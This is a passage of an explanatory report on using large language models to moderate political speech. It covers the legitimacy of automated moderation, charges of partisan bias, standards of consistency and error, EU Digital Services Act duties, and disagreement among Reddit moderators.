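According to Neumann and colleagues, moderation has always involved more than applying rules. Moderators discuss edge cases, users appeal, and communities revise their norms as words change meaning. Replacing this process with a prompt may cause the greatest loss in forums run by volunteers. If they stop applying the rules themselves, they lose the experience that helped them improve those rules, and some may keep the prompt secret so that users cannot work around it. Political vocabulary also keeps changing, while a model learns from past language.

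A model's decisions could get their authority from the people who write its policy and hear appeals, just as a speed camera's fines get theirs from the legislature that set the limit and the court that hears the driver's objection. The camera does not deliberate, but few people think that makes its fines illegitimate. Neumann and colleagues object that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, but neither can a camera, and the company that uses the model can take responsibility for what it decides.

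The comparison to a speed limit works for easy cases but fails for contested ones. Unlike a car's speed, whether "Republicans are a cancer" describes people as subhuman depends on how someone understands the rule, so whoever decides the case also decides part of what the rule means. If a model makes that choice across millions of posts before any person considers it, it has in practice extended the policy.

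### Rules rewritten to suit the model

Platforms may also start writing policies that models can apply easily, even if other policies would serve users better. Palla and colleagues call this technological determinism. Models handle clear, structured text well, so policy writers may drop exceptions that depend on context and reduce complicated questions to a yes or no. Palla and colleagues compare the danger to the US Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made local stations' programmes more alike and pushed varied communities towards mainstream norms. Neumann and colleagues add that a community's rules could then change whenever the models do.

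Suppose the invented rule had an exception for people who quote an insult to condemn it. If a model applied the exception unevenly, the platform might replace the whole rule with a list of banned words. Its decisions would become more consistent on nearly every measure, but it would also remove posts by people who quoted "Republicans are a cancer" to object to it. A consistency score can therefore rise because the policy has become cruder, so anyone comparing scores over time needs to check whether the rule changed.

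Both papers present this as a risk, and neither reports seeing it on a platform. Developers' work does show signs of the pressure. CoPE's team left out rules that depend on truth or intent, and OpenAI found that short policies worked best. But platforms had already simplified their rules for human reviewers, so some nuance was lost before language models arrived. Better models could reverse the trend if they can apply exceptions that a hurried reviewer could not.

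### What the Oversight Board and campaigners ask for

The main outside bodies accept that platforms will use AI and argue about the conditions for its use. In their March statement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs worried about language models deciding which speech stays up "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". Aswad and colleagues asked companies to explain how they align models with human rights standards and to audit the models' actual performance regularly. They also called for independent oversight, whether people or AI make the decisions.

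The Board then opened an inquiry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, promises guidance for all companies that use language models this way. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. It asked the public for comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
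- how to route posts and escalate them to people
- how to let models analyse context without bias or invented output
- performance in languages with little training data, and on images, video and audio
- how to explain decisions to users and handle appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The announcement does not list political speech as a separate subject, and the Oversight Board had not published its report by early December 2026. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026) concerns refusals to write political criticism, not decisions about existing posts.

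The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, changed its position on automated moderation as the technology spread. In 2020 it wanted such moderation to be temporary. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, now treat it as permanent and set out conditions for its use. They want automated systems to help human moderators, not replace them, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly. They also want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias and publish assessments of its effect on human rights. The EFF also says governments should not mandate automated moderation, or dictate platforms' design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression.

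York and McSherry support their case with leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure is evidence of the errors unaudited automation can make, but those algorithms predate Meta's current language models, so it does not measure how the new systems perform.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online and works with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, takes a more favourable view of AI in its comment to the Board's inquiry. It sees AI as a chance to enforce existing rules more fully. It worries mainly about missed violations, such as posts that use a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, and about lenient treatment of accounts with many followers, while the EFF gives more weight to wrongful removals. CyberWell still asks for human review of complex cases, especially after violent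 incidents, and for regular figures on errors and appeals.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) makes similar demands based on international standards for business. Under these standards, companies should consult the people affected and give them access to a remedy, which a platform cannot do with an accurate model alone.

### How far the replies reach

The legitimacy argument is also weaker because human enforcement seldom resembled the deliberation that critics describe. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, described outsourced moderators as poorly paid and poorly trained, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 practitioners and concluded that technology companies fail to moderate consistently, transparently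 or accountably. Even the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes Meta's decisions as "long made behind closed doors".

That record shows that the old system lacked authority too, but it does not give a model any. Human review also had a less visible use in drafting policy. Palla and colleagues describe annotators who tested drafts against edge cases and told the writers what was unclear. OpenAI's 2023 method kept some of that feedback by having experts study their disagreements with GPT-4, but those experts worked for the company and did not represent its users.

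Another reply is that platforms can log and publish their prompts, which nobody can do with the habits of a thousand reviewers. *Position: Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* proposes a public repository of government prompts with version histories. A similar archive for platforms would let users see and criticise the exact text the model received. But a platform could publish only its own layer of instructions, and the text would not show how the model applied them. For example, a 2025 US executive order on AI for federal agencies lets vendors offer a system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh object that the guidance for carrying out the order does not clearly require anyone to test the prompt's effect. They regard disclosure as a starting point that cannot replace evidence of how the model behaves.

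The best reply to the concern about legitimacy is that people can still decide appeals. A model could make the first decision and then help the user contest it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, describes models that explain a violation in plain language and summarise the user's objections for a human reviewer. This works only if a person decides the appeal, and users of Meta's platforms have already complained of appeals handled only by AI. It also helps only those who appeal. If a model wrongly removed 1,000 political posts and 50 authors appealed, a flawless human panel would restore 50 posts. To help the other 950 authors, the platform would have to revise the policy to reflect the panel's rulings and rerun the old decisions.

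Measurement can check whether a platform keeps its promises, for example by counting how many appeals reach a person and how many rulings lead to a change in policy, but it cannot settle who should have the final word on a contested post or whether users had a fair say in the rule. Measurement can also test Huang's proposal that models separate hard cases from easy ones and people deliberate on the hard ones. That plan depends on the model identifying hard cases, and models that reason before they answer tend to sound certain even about borderline posts. A platform could give its model posts on which trained moderators had disagreed and count how many it decided alone, without the human deliberation the plan requires.

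## The view that enforcement favours one political side

Many complaints about moderation, whether by people or models, are about whose posts are removed. US conservatives have long argued that platforms suppress the right, and since 2025 the federal government has taken up this argument. Other critics think platforms now favour the right, or whoever holds power. A platform that adopts language models could preserve an existing political bias through the wording of its policy or by training a model on past decisions.

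### The charges

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) sets out the conservative case. Ferguson, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, wrote that the major platforms "seemed to censor in lockstep". By his account, they banned dissent on the origins of COVID-19, mask mandates, vaccines, "transgenderism" and the integrity of the 2020 election, and they all banned Donald Trump at about the same time in early 2021. He argued that the companies may have broken antitrust law if they had agreed on such rules among themselves. He did not think honest disclosure of the rules would be enough, because a user banned from one platform may have no real substitute.

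In February 2025, a month after Ferguson became its chair, the FTC opened a public inquiry into what it called censorship by technology platforms. The FTC (2025) asked how platforms deny or degrade users' access to services because of their speech or affiliations, and invited comments from people whom platforms had banned, demonetised or made less visible. Investigators can use the more than 3,000 comments it received to find cases worth examining, but not to establish how often platforms treat one side worse, because people who had no trouble had little reason to write.

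*FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (Insurance Journal, August 2026) reported that the FTC had nearly finished preparing for a possible lawsuit against YouTube, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Investigators were examining whether YouTube broke its own policies when it banned or demoted content, and so deceived users who had signed up believing they could post it. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," Ferguson said that month, without naming a company. His theory depends on whether a platform's enforcement matches its written rules, and it has little precedent in consumer protection law. News outlets had not reported a filing by early December.

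State officials have made similar complaints. Sixteen states wrote to YouTube because it appeared to be suppressing the conservative outlet The Blaze and an Iowa commentator after promising Congress to protect a range of viewpoints, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Urges YouTube to Stop Censoring Conservative Voices* (2026). The FTC (2026) has proposed a policy statement on AI under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's output for undisclosed ideological purposes.

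Critics of the inquiry see a slant in the other direction. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) collected fourteen replies from researchers, several of whom argued that platforms' recommendation systems favour the right. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, for example, reported that before Germany's 2025 election, posts by politicians of the far-right AfD received 38% of all views among eight parties in X's algorithmic feed, partly because users engaged with them more. These figures do not settle a dispute about enforcement, because a platform could promote a party's posts and still remove too many of them. Another contributor, Fil Menczer, mentioned reports that X had suspended several liberal journalists under Elon Musk, which bears more directly on enforcement but involves only a few cases.

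Others think platforms yield to whoever is in office. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt accused Pam Bondi, a former attorney general in the Trump administration, of getting Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps she disliked. Iowa's attorney general similarly accused the Biden administration of repeatedly pressing YouTube to suppress political messages. Ferguson acknowledges that when several states sued over such pressure, the Supreme Court concluded they had not shown that government coercion caused the removals. If platforms yield to officials, the slant could change direction with each election, and an audit done under one administration would be a poor guide to enforcement under the next.

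Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, reviewed eight years of research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. She found little evidence that conservatives are moderated more because of their views. She concluded that when platforms do restrict speech that breaks no rule, the burden falls overwhelmingly on marginalised groups, including LGBTQ+ people and religious minorities.

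### When the rule itself is in dispute

Meta's loosening of its hate speech rule in January 2025 shows why checking decisions against a policy cannot settle some accusations of slant. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said Meta would remove restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" (Fortune, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress.

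According to The Star's *Campaigners fear spike in hate speech as Meta lifts restrictions* (2025), Meta removed bans on calling transgender or non-binary people "it", women "household objects or property" and Black people "farm equipment". Kaplan's argument explains the changes on immigration and gender more easily than the removal of the ban on calling Black people "farm equipment". The LGBTQ+ advocacy group GLAAD said that removing such rules made Meta's platforms unsafe. Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, which compares the old and new texts, notes that several kinds of speech Meta now allows are illegal in most European countries.

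Free-speech groups were more favourable. FIRE, a US free-expression group, welcomed the changes and highlighted Meta's admission that 10–20% of its millions of daily removals were mistakes. The EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition that automated systems had made many errors. It cited reports that some of those errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would apply the looser rules uniformly, beyond the most heated US political topics.

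Under the old rule, moderators were correct to remove a post calling a transgender politician "it", but under the new rule this would be a false removal unless the post broke some other rule. A model that removed the post before the change and left it up afterwards would have followed the policy both times. Supporters of the change thought the old rule favoured one side of a political argument, while opponents thought the new rule exposed vulnerable people to abuse. Measuring how faithfully a moderator applies the policy cannot show which group is right.

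### Three meanings of slant

Even when everyone accepts the rule, people who accuse a platform of slant may mean different things:

- Unequal outcomes: the platform removes more posts, or suspends more accounts, from one side.
- Unequal error rates: the platform wrongly removes a larger share of one side's permitted posts, or misses a larger share of the other side's violations.
- Unequal treatment of identical posts: the platform removes a post about one party and keeps the same post about another.

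A moderator can have the same error rates for two groups and still remove a much larger share of one group's posts. In an invented example, groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts. Group A breaks the rule in 2% of its posts and group B in 6%. A human or model moderator catches 80% of each group's violations and wrongly removes 1% of each group's permitted posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
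| Posts that break the rule | 200 | 600 |
| Violations removed | 160 | 480 |
| Permitted posts removed | 98 | 94 |
| Total removed | 258 | 574 |
| Share of removals that are false | 38% | 16% |

The moderator made errors at the same rates for both groups, but members of either group may see the results as proof of bias against them. Group B lost 2.2 times as many posts as Group A, while 38% of the removals in Group A were mistakes, compared with 16% in Group B. These differences come entirely from Group B breaking the rule more often.

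A formula makes the cause clearer. If a group breaks the rule in a share $b$ of its posts, and the moderator catches a share $r$ of violations and wrongly removes a share $f$ of permitted posts, then

$$\text{false share of removals} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + rb}.$$

If a moderator removes 1% of the posts that comply with a policy and 80% of the posts that violate it, the share of its removals that are mistaken falls as violations become more common. An auditor who looked only at removed posts could therefore conclude that the moderator was careless with group A, when group A had only violated the policy less often. To find the error rates, the auditor also has to sample posts that the moderator left up.

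The same totals could come from a moderator that really is biased against group B, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by counting removals. Suppose group B, like group A, broke the rule in only 2% of its posts, and the moderator still caught 80% of those violations. To reach 574 removals, it would also have to remove 414 permitted posts, which is 4.2% of group B's permitted posts, compared with 1% of group A's.

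Forcing the two groups' removal totals to match can also create a slant. In the original example, a platform could cut group B's removals to 258 by catching fewer of its violations. If it still wrongly removed 94 permitted posts, it would catch only 164 of group B's 600 violations, about 27%, while catching 80% of group A's.

Political opponents may reject the reference labels used to calculate error rates. Researchers have tested language models without such labels by comparing their decisions on matched pairs of posts that differ only in political side. But a model can label both posts in every pair the same and still make more mistakes about one side. For example, if it misreads irony and one party's supporters use irony more, it may wrongly remove more of their posts.

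### Who was suspended from Twitter, and what they shared

Mosleh and four colleagues examined unequal outcomes in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, published in *Nature* in October 2024. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each user had shared in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended.

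Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users who shared the Trump hashtag, about 4.4 times the 4.5% suspended among those who shared the Biden hashtag. To compare the two groups' behaviour, the researchers selected 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because conservatives might reject those ratings, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people.

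According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, this panel was a nationally representative, politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats. By its ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. The Trump group also shared far more such links by the Republicans' ratings alone. The panel gave relatively high ratings to the *New York Post* as well as the *New York Times*, so it did not simply mark down conservative outlets. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

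The result undermines the argument that unequal suspensions show bias, but it does not prove that Twitter was fair. The researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account, and sharing a link to an unreliable site did not necessarily break a rule. Accounts in the Trump group were also rated more likely to be bots, as Macpherson notes. David Broniatowski, a contributor to Jackson's collection, recalls that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which falls within the study's nine months. Some of the gap may come from those removals. Mosleh and his colleagues accept that their analysis cannot rule out bias, and that users who posted about the election do not represent Americans in general. Twitter also made these suspensions before platforms began giving their policies to language models.

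A 2020 study of YouTube that Macpherson describes came closer to comparing similar videos. YouTube was more likely to moderate comments under right-leaning videos than left-leaning ones, but the gap disappeared once the researchers balanced the two groups on characteristics such as extreme content, misinformation and the share of dislikes. However, they used fact-checks to identify misinformation. If the fact-checks were slanted against the right, balancing the groups on them would have hidden part of any bias in YouTube's moderation.

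### Whether the classification is slanted

Ferguson makes that objection strongly, calling "misinformation" "Newspeak for ideas and speech inconsistent with progressive orthodoxy". He also thinks that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, overlooks the failings of left-leaning outlets. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) puts the point more neutrally in its response to the FTC's inquiry. It says that if the people who classify content are biased, a study that relies on their classifications may find no bias in moderation only because its measure shares their bias.

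The Republican-only ratings are a strong reply on the narrow question of which sites are unreliable, because Republicans themselves set the standard. Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts, provides a separate check that relies on agreement among users with diverse views rather than on professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that these users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X, so their numbers do not explain the gap.

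Crowd ratings can also be biased. Grabowicz suggests that Community Notes might lean right if right-wing users take part more often, though his team had not tested this. Such a lean would make the gap that Renault and colleagues found harder to attribute to hostility towards Republicans.

These replies work best for factual claims and the sites that publish them. The panel in the *Nature* study rated whole sites, and an unreliable site can publish a true story. Ferguson's list also includes dissent on mask mandates, which is partly about how much the state may require of people. Republicans and Democrats could agree on how trustworthy every news site is and still disagree about whether a platform should restrict such dissent.

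## What standard of consistency to demand

People who disagree about what a platform should forbid can still ask it to apply its rules consistently. The practitioners in Blackwell's workshops gave two practical reasons for consistency. Users who see uneven enforcement cannot tell what the rules are, so more of them break the rules by mistake, and scammers and other bad actors learn that breaking the rules is worth the risk. But consistency can mean at least five things, and a platform that satisfies one may have to violate another.

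### Five candidate standards

The most familiar standard is that a model should match human moderators. If trained moderators keep both cancer posts, the model should keep both. Most accuracy scores use this standard, but a model that meets it also copies the moderators' faults. If moderators removed the Republican post 30% of the time and the Democratic post 50% of the time, a model that matched them exactly would have the same 20-point gap.

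One could also demand that decisions stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the party named, a comma in the post or a synonym in the rule. By this standard, the two cancer posts should get the same label under the invented rule. But in the example just given, a model could not treat the two posts alike and also match the moderators.

Equal error rates across political sides, one of the three meanings of slant, can conflict with equal treatment of otherwise identical posts. Suppose a model misreads jokes and wrongly removes 3% of permitted posts about Republicans but only 1% of those about Democrats. The platform could close the gap by raising the removal threshold for posts about Republicans from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the model scores both cancer posts 0.7, the platform would keep the one about Republicans and remove the one about Democrats. Teaching the model to recognise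 jokes would help meet both standards, but it takes longer than changing a threshold.

Stability over time means that the same post gets the same decision next month unless the policy has changed. Users who learned the rule from earlier decisions have good reason to want this. But taken literally, this standard would stop a platform from correcting its mistakes. If last month's model misclassified the Republican post as a threat and this month's does not, the decision should change even though the policy has not. A workable version lets decisions change for a stated reason. The platform would run a new model on old posts before switching to it, examine the labels that changed and record why it accepted them.

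The last candidate is to send doubtful cases to people and give users reasons for the outcome. The cancer posts suit this treatment because careful readers disagree about them. *CoPE* notes that frontline policies often include instructions on when to escalate a post, but that careful examination is too slow for all but a tiny fraction of decisions. Some platforms escalate posts to another model instead. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes systems in which small, fast models pass sarcasm and other grey areas to a large language model. This may improve accuracy but adds no human judgement.

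Reasons are worth demanding even when people still disagree about the outcome. Majumdar and colleagues showed annotators posts that one model had called rude and another had called safe. The annotators agreed more often on which model had better support in the policy than on which had made the better decision.

Platforms should test escalation for consistency separately. If a model rules on a Republican post at once but sends a similar Democratic post to human review, the Democratic post's author may wait days longer for a decision. Human reviewers also vary more in their rulings than a model does, so a platform that escalates a post should record the ruling and apply it to the next similar one.

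### Why a steady answer is not enough

A system that removes nothing does very well on most of these standards. Its flip rate is zero, and its error rates are equal across parties, because it makes no false removals and misses every violation on both sides. It also agrees with human moderators about most posts, since violations are rare. For that reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn against relying on raw accuracy.

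The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives a more general account of the problem in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in expert judgement. In one of their studies, insurance underwriters set prices for the same cases, and the typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, about five times what the company's executives expected. The book separates such variation, which it calls noise, from bias, the average error:

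$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

Suppose the correct severity of the Republican post under a policy is 4 out of 10, and five reviewers rate it 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Their average is 5, so their bias is 1. Their noise² is 5.2, and adding the squared bias gives a mean squared error of 6.2. A model that always answers 7 is perfectly consistent, but its bias is 3, so its mean squared error is 9, which is higher than the reviewers'. This calculation requires a correct rating, however, and people may not agree on one for contested speech.

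A test should therefore pair each change that ought to leave the label alone with a change that ought to alter it, as Weng and colleagues do with their strict and lenient policies. Testers call the first requirement invariance and the second sensitivity. The pairs below use posts that clearly break the invented rule, so that nobody can dispute the starting label:

| What changes | The label should stay the same | The label should change |
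|---|---|---|
| The post | "Republicans are subhuman" becomes "Democrats are subhuman" | "Republicans are subhuman" becomes "The Republican budget is a disgrace" |
| The rule | "Describe people as subhuman" becomes "call people less than human" | The word "party" disappears from the rule |
| The context | The author gains followers | The author quotes the insult to condemn it, and the rule exempts such quotations |
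| The date | A month passes under the same rule | A month passes and the platform lifts its ban on insulting party members |

Each column gets a separate score. A system that allows everything scores perfectly in the first column because it never changes a label, but it never makes a correct change in the second. One that tosses a coin for each label changes half its labels in the first column and gets both labels right in a quarter of the pairs in the second. A keyword filter that removes any post containing "subhuman" would pass the party swap but fail the test that removes "party" from the rule, because the filter ignores the policy.

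The same pairing applies to escalation. A model that sends every post to human moderators treats all posts alike but leaves them with all the work. A model should decide the clear posts in the table itself and send the cancer posts to moderators.

Clear posts show whether a model responds to the rule at all, but good results on them do not carry over to contested posts. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones can hide a system's weaknesses. A tester can require a model to treat the cancer posts equally and to shift in the expected direction when the rule changes, but should report those results separately.

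### Who decides which differences matter

The demand for invariance is a version of the principle of justice, usually traced to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this principle is incomplete until someone decides which differences count, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that the principle adds nothing to the rules that define the categories. It is still a useful check on moderators, because it bars them from adopting a rule for everyone and then quietly abandoning it for one party.

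The invented rule names no particular party, so it requires the same decision on the two cancer posts. Other swaps are harder to judge. One reader may think an insult aimed at a governing party deserves more tolerance than the same insult aimed at a small opposition party. Another may want stricter enforcement against insults aimed at a party whose members have recently been attacked. The rule mentions neither power nor recent violence, so a model that relied on them would be adding to it. The platform might have good reasons to add these factors, but it should write them into the policy before a model uses them.

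The people who build the tests often decide which differences count. An auditor who swaps "Republicans" for "Democrats" assumes that the rule treats the parties as interchangeable. That assumption is safe here, but it may fail if the swap also changes the facts, as in a post about a party's record in office. Auditors should publish a list of the changes they consider irrelevant before they run the test, and ask critics from both sides to object. If an objection shows that the policy is unclear or doesn't cover the case, the platform has to decide what the policy requires before anyone can count a different label as the model's error.

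Software can make this choice less visibly. *Case as Judge* comes close to a mechanical version of treating like cases alike. Twenty senior moderators labelled an initial set of cases over five rounds. For each new post, the system finds similar stored cases and counts each one toward the label only if its similarity to the post reaches a set threshold. Cases whose risks are more implicit have higher thresholds, which reduces wrongful flags.

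But two posts can be similar in meaning and still differ in a way that matters for moderation. "Republicans are a cancer" is close to "Anyone who says Republicans are a cancer should be ashamed", although the second condemns the first. Moderators can store an example of each, but only after they notice the distinction. Palla and colleagues recommend libraries of such edge cases, including satire and regional references, to find where a prompt reduces a complicated judgement to a simple yes or no.

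### Precise rules and open standards

How much consistency a platform can reasonably demand also depends on how it writes its policy. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes precise rules from open standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a judge works out what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they tend to be the better choice for conduct that happens often.

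Political insults happen constantly, which favours a precise rule. A platform could tell moderators to remove every post with "cancer" and a party's name in the same sentence. Moderators would almost never disagree about how to apply that rule, but they would also have to remove "Republicans voted to fund cancer research". An open standard, such as "remove posts that degrade people beyond the bounds of political debate", would allow them to keep that post but leave each moderator to decide where the bounds are. The invented rule falls in between, because its list of protected characteristics is fairly precise while "subhuman" is open to interpretation.

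*Noise* describes Facebook's attempt to combine public standards in fairly open language with much more exact internal instructions for reviewers. The instructions reduce variation between reviewers, but users who have only the public text cannot fully predict the decisions.

Language models change Kaplow's comparison of costs. Applying an open standard to a million posts once took a million human judgements. A model can now do it cheaply, but its labels also determine what the standard means wherever the platform has not. If a precise rule produces different labels after a harmless rewording, the model or the prompt is at fault. Consistent labels under an open standard, however, may only show that the model applies the same debatable reading every time. A platform that uses open standards should therefore give fuller reasons, escalate more posts and publish its rulings, so that it can write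 rules for recurring questions.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, makes several of these demands legal duties. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 14 requires platforms to explain in their terms how they use algorithms and human review to moderate content. They must enforce those terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for freedom of expression and media pluralism. This covers rules that platforms write for themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced such rules.

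If a model removed an EU user's Republican post, Article 17 would require the platform to tell the user which rule the post broke, why, and whether it had used automated means. The user would then have at least six months to complain free of charge under Article 20. The model may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Article 20 does not specify how closely a person must examine each complaint, so it is unclear whether quickly approving a model's draft would be enough. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body under Article 21, whose decision does not bind the platform. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, concludes that EU law in effect requires a mix of automation and human oversight.

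The duty to publish error figures is weaker. Article 15 requires most platforms to report, at least once a year, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* standardised the reports for data from July 2025, and the first ones were due in early 2026. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, notes that the templates call for accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method of calculation, but it also identifies two gaps in the law. The law does not define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that it did not reverse on appeal, and then improve the figure by granting fewer appeals. The law also does not require platforms to set a target in advance.

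Platforms' published figures on automated moderation need careful reading. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that most platforms reported near-perfect performance, with a few exceptions on recall. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of automated moderation in their summary reports but did not classify any of their individual statements of reasons as fully automated. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of automated decisions cannot show whether the decisions were right, because somebody has to judge them. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by language, but the law does not require a separate figure for political speech or a test with matched pairs.

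Appeals provide some evidence. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems, according to the Commission. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Users choose which decisions to contest, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole.

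Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals can still set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform reverses $R$ removals on appeal, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of those reversals were themselves mistaken or had nothing to do with an error, then the number of wrongful removals $F$ satisfies

$$F \geq (1-\varepsilon)R.$$

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises an error rate of no more than 3%, removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36.2% of the reversals restored posts that had been rightly removed. This holds even if the users who appealed were not typical, because wrongful removals that nobody appealed would only add to the number of errors. But the method cannot show that a platform met its target, and they say that it cannot detect discrimination. If one party's supporters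 appeal less often, their wrongful removals are less likely to be counted.

The EU is still adjusting how the Digital Services Act works. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, giving the company four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Four days later, the Commission opened a consultation for an evaluation of the law, including its rules on complaints, and it aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

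### Whether models should meet a stricter standard than people

The main argument for holding models to a stricter standard than human reviewers is that a model can repeat the same mistake across many posts. Suppose 1,000 users post "Republicans are a cancer" in the week before an election, and the correct decision is to keep the posts. If 1,000 reviewers each judge one post and independently have a 10% chance of making a mistake, they will wrongly remove about 100 posts, usually between 80 and 120. A model that has a 10% chance of misreading the phrase and treats every copy alike will wrongly remove either none of the posts or all 1,000. The expected number of mistakes is 100 in both cases, but the model's worst case is far larger. Asking the same model to check its own decisions may not help, whereas a second human reviewer has a fair chance of catching the first one's mistake. A stricter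 standard is also practical, since models are much easier to test than people.

However, a stricter standard could leave users worse off. If a model has a false removal rate of 4% and human reviewers have a rate of 6%, a platform that keeps the reviewers because the model misses a 2% target will wrongly remove more posts. Human mistakes are also partly correlated, because reviewers share training and instructions, and one badly written instruction can mislead all of them. Even when mistakes are independent, a user who loses a post to a tired reviewer does not benefit from another reviewer's leniency elsewhere.

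These arguments support different requirements for different kinds of error. A platform can reasonably require a model to do no worse than the people it replaces on overall rates of false removals and missed violations, if the platform measures political posts separately. It should demand more of a model than it could of people on matched pairs and harmless rewordings, because the tests are easy to run and a failure would affect every similar post.

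Article 20 of the DSA requires a platform to reverse a decision when a complaint shows it was wrong, but has no rule for similar posts whose authors did not complain. A stricter standard for models should require the platform to recheck those posts too.

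## Agreement with human moderators, and among them

Most studies of language models as moderators measure how often the models agree with people. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other, because no model can agree with both moderators when they reach opposite decisions.

### How often moderators overrule each other

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, called subreddits, under each community's own rules. Some subreddits publish a log of every moderation action, and *The Gray Area* analyses five years of logs from 24 of them. Most are political or controversial, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so the sample is close to the kind of speech at issue, though it does not represent Reddit as a whole. The logs cover 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, by 783 people and 67 bots. The researchers excluded everything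 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in case moderators had begun to use language models.

A comment counted as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Bots took part in 46% of this disputed activity, usually when a person restored a comment that a keyword filter had removed. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on its list for a banned topic. The other 54% involved only people. When one person reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience as a moderator, so some of these disputes may be corrections of newer moderators' mistakes.

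Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only about 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another, were also more common in disputed cases. Whether a post breaks these rules often depends on what its author meant. Moderators seldom disagreed about spam or formatting.

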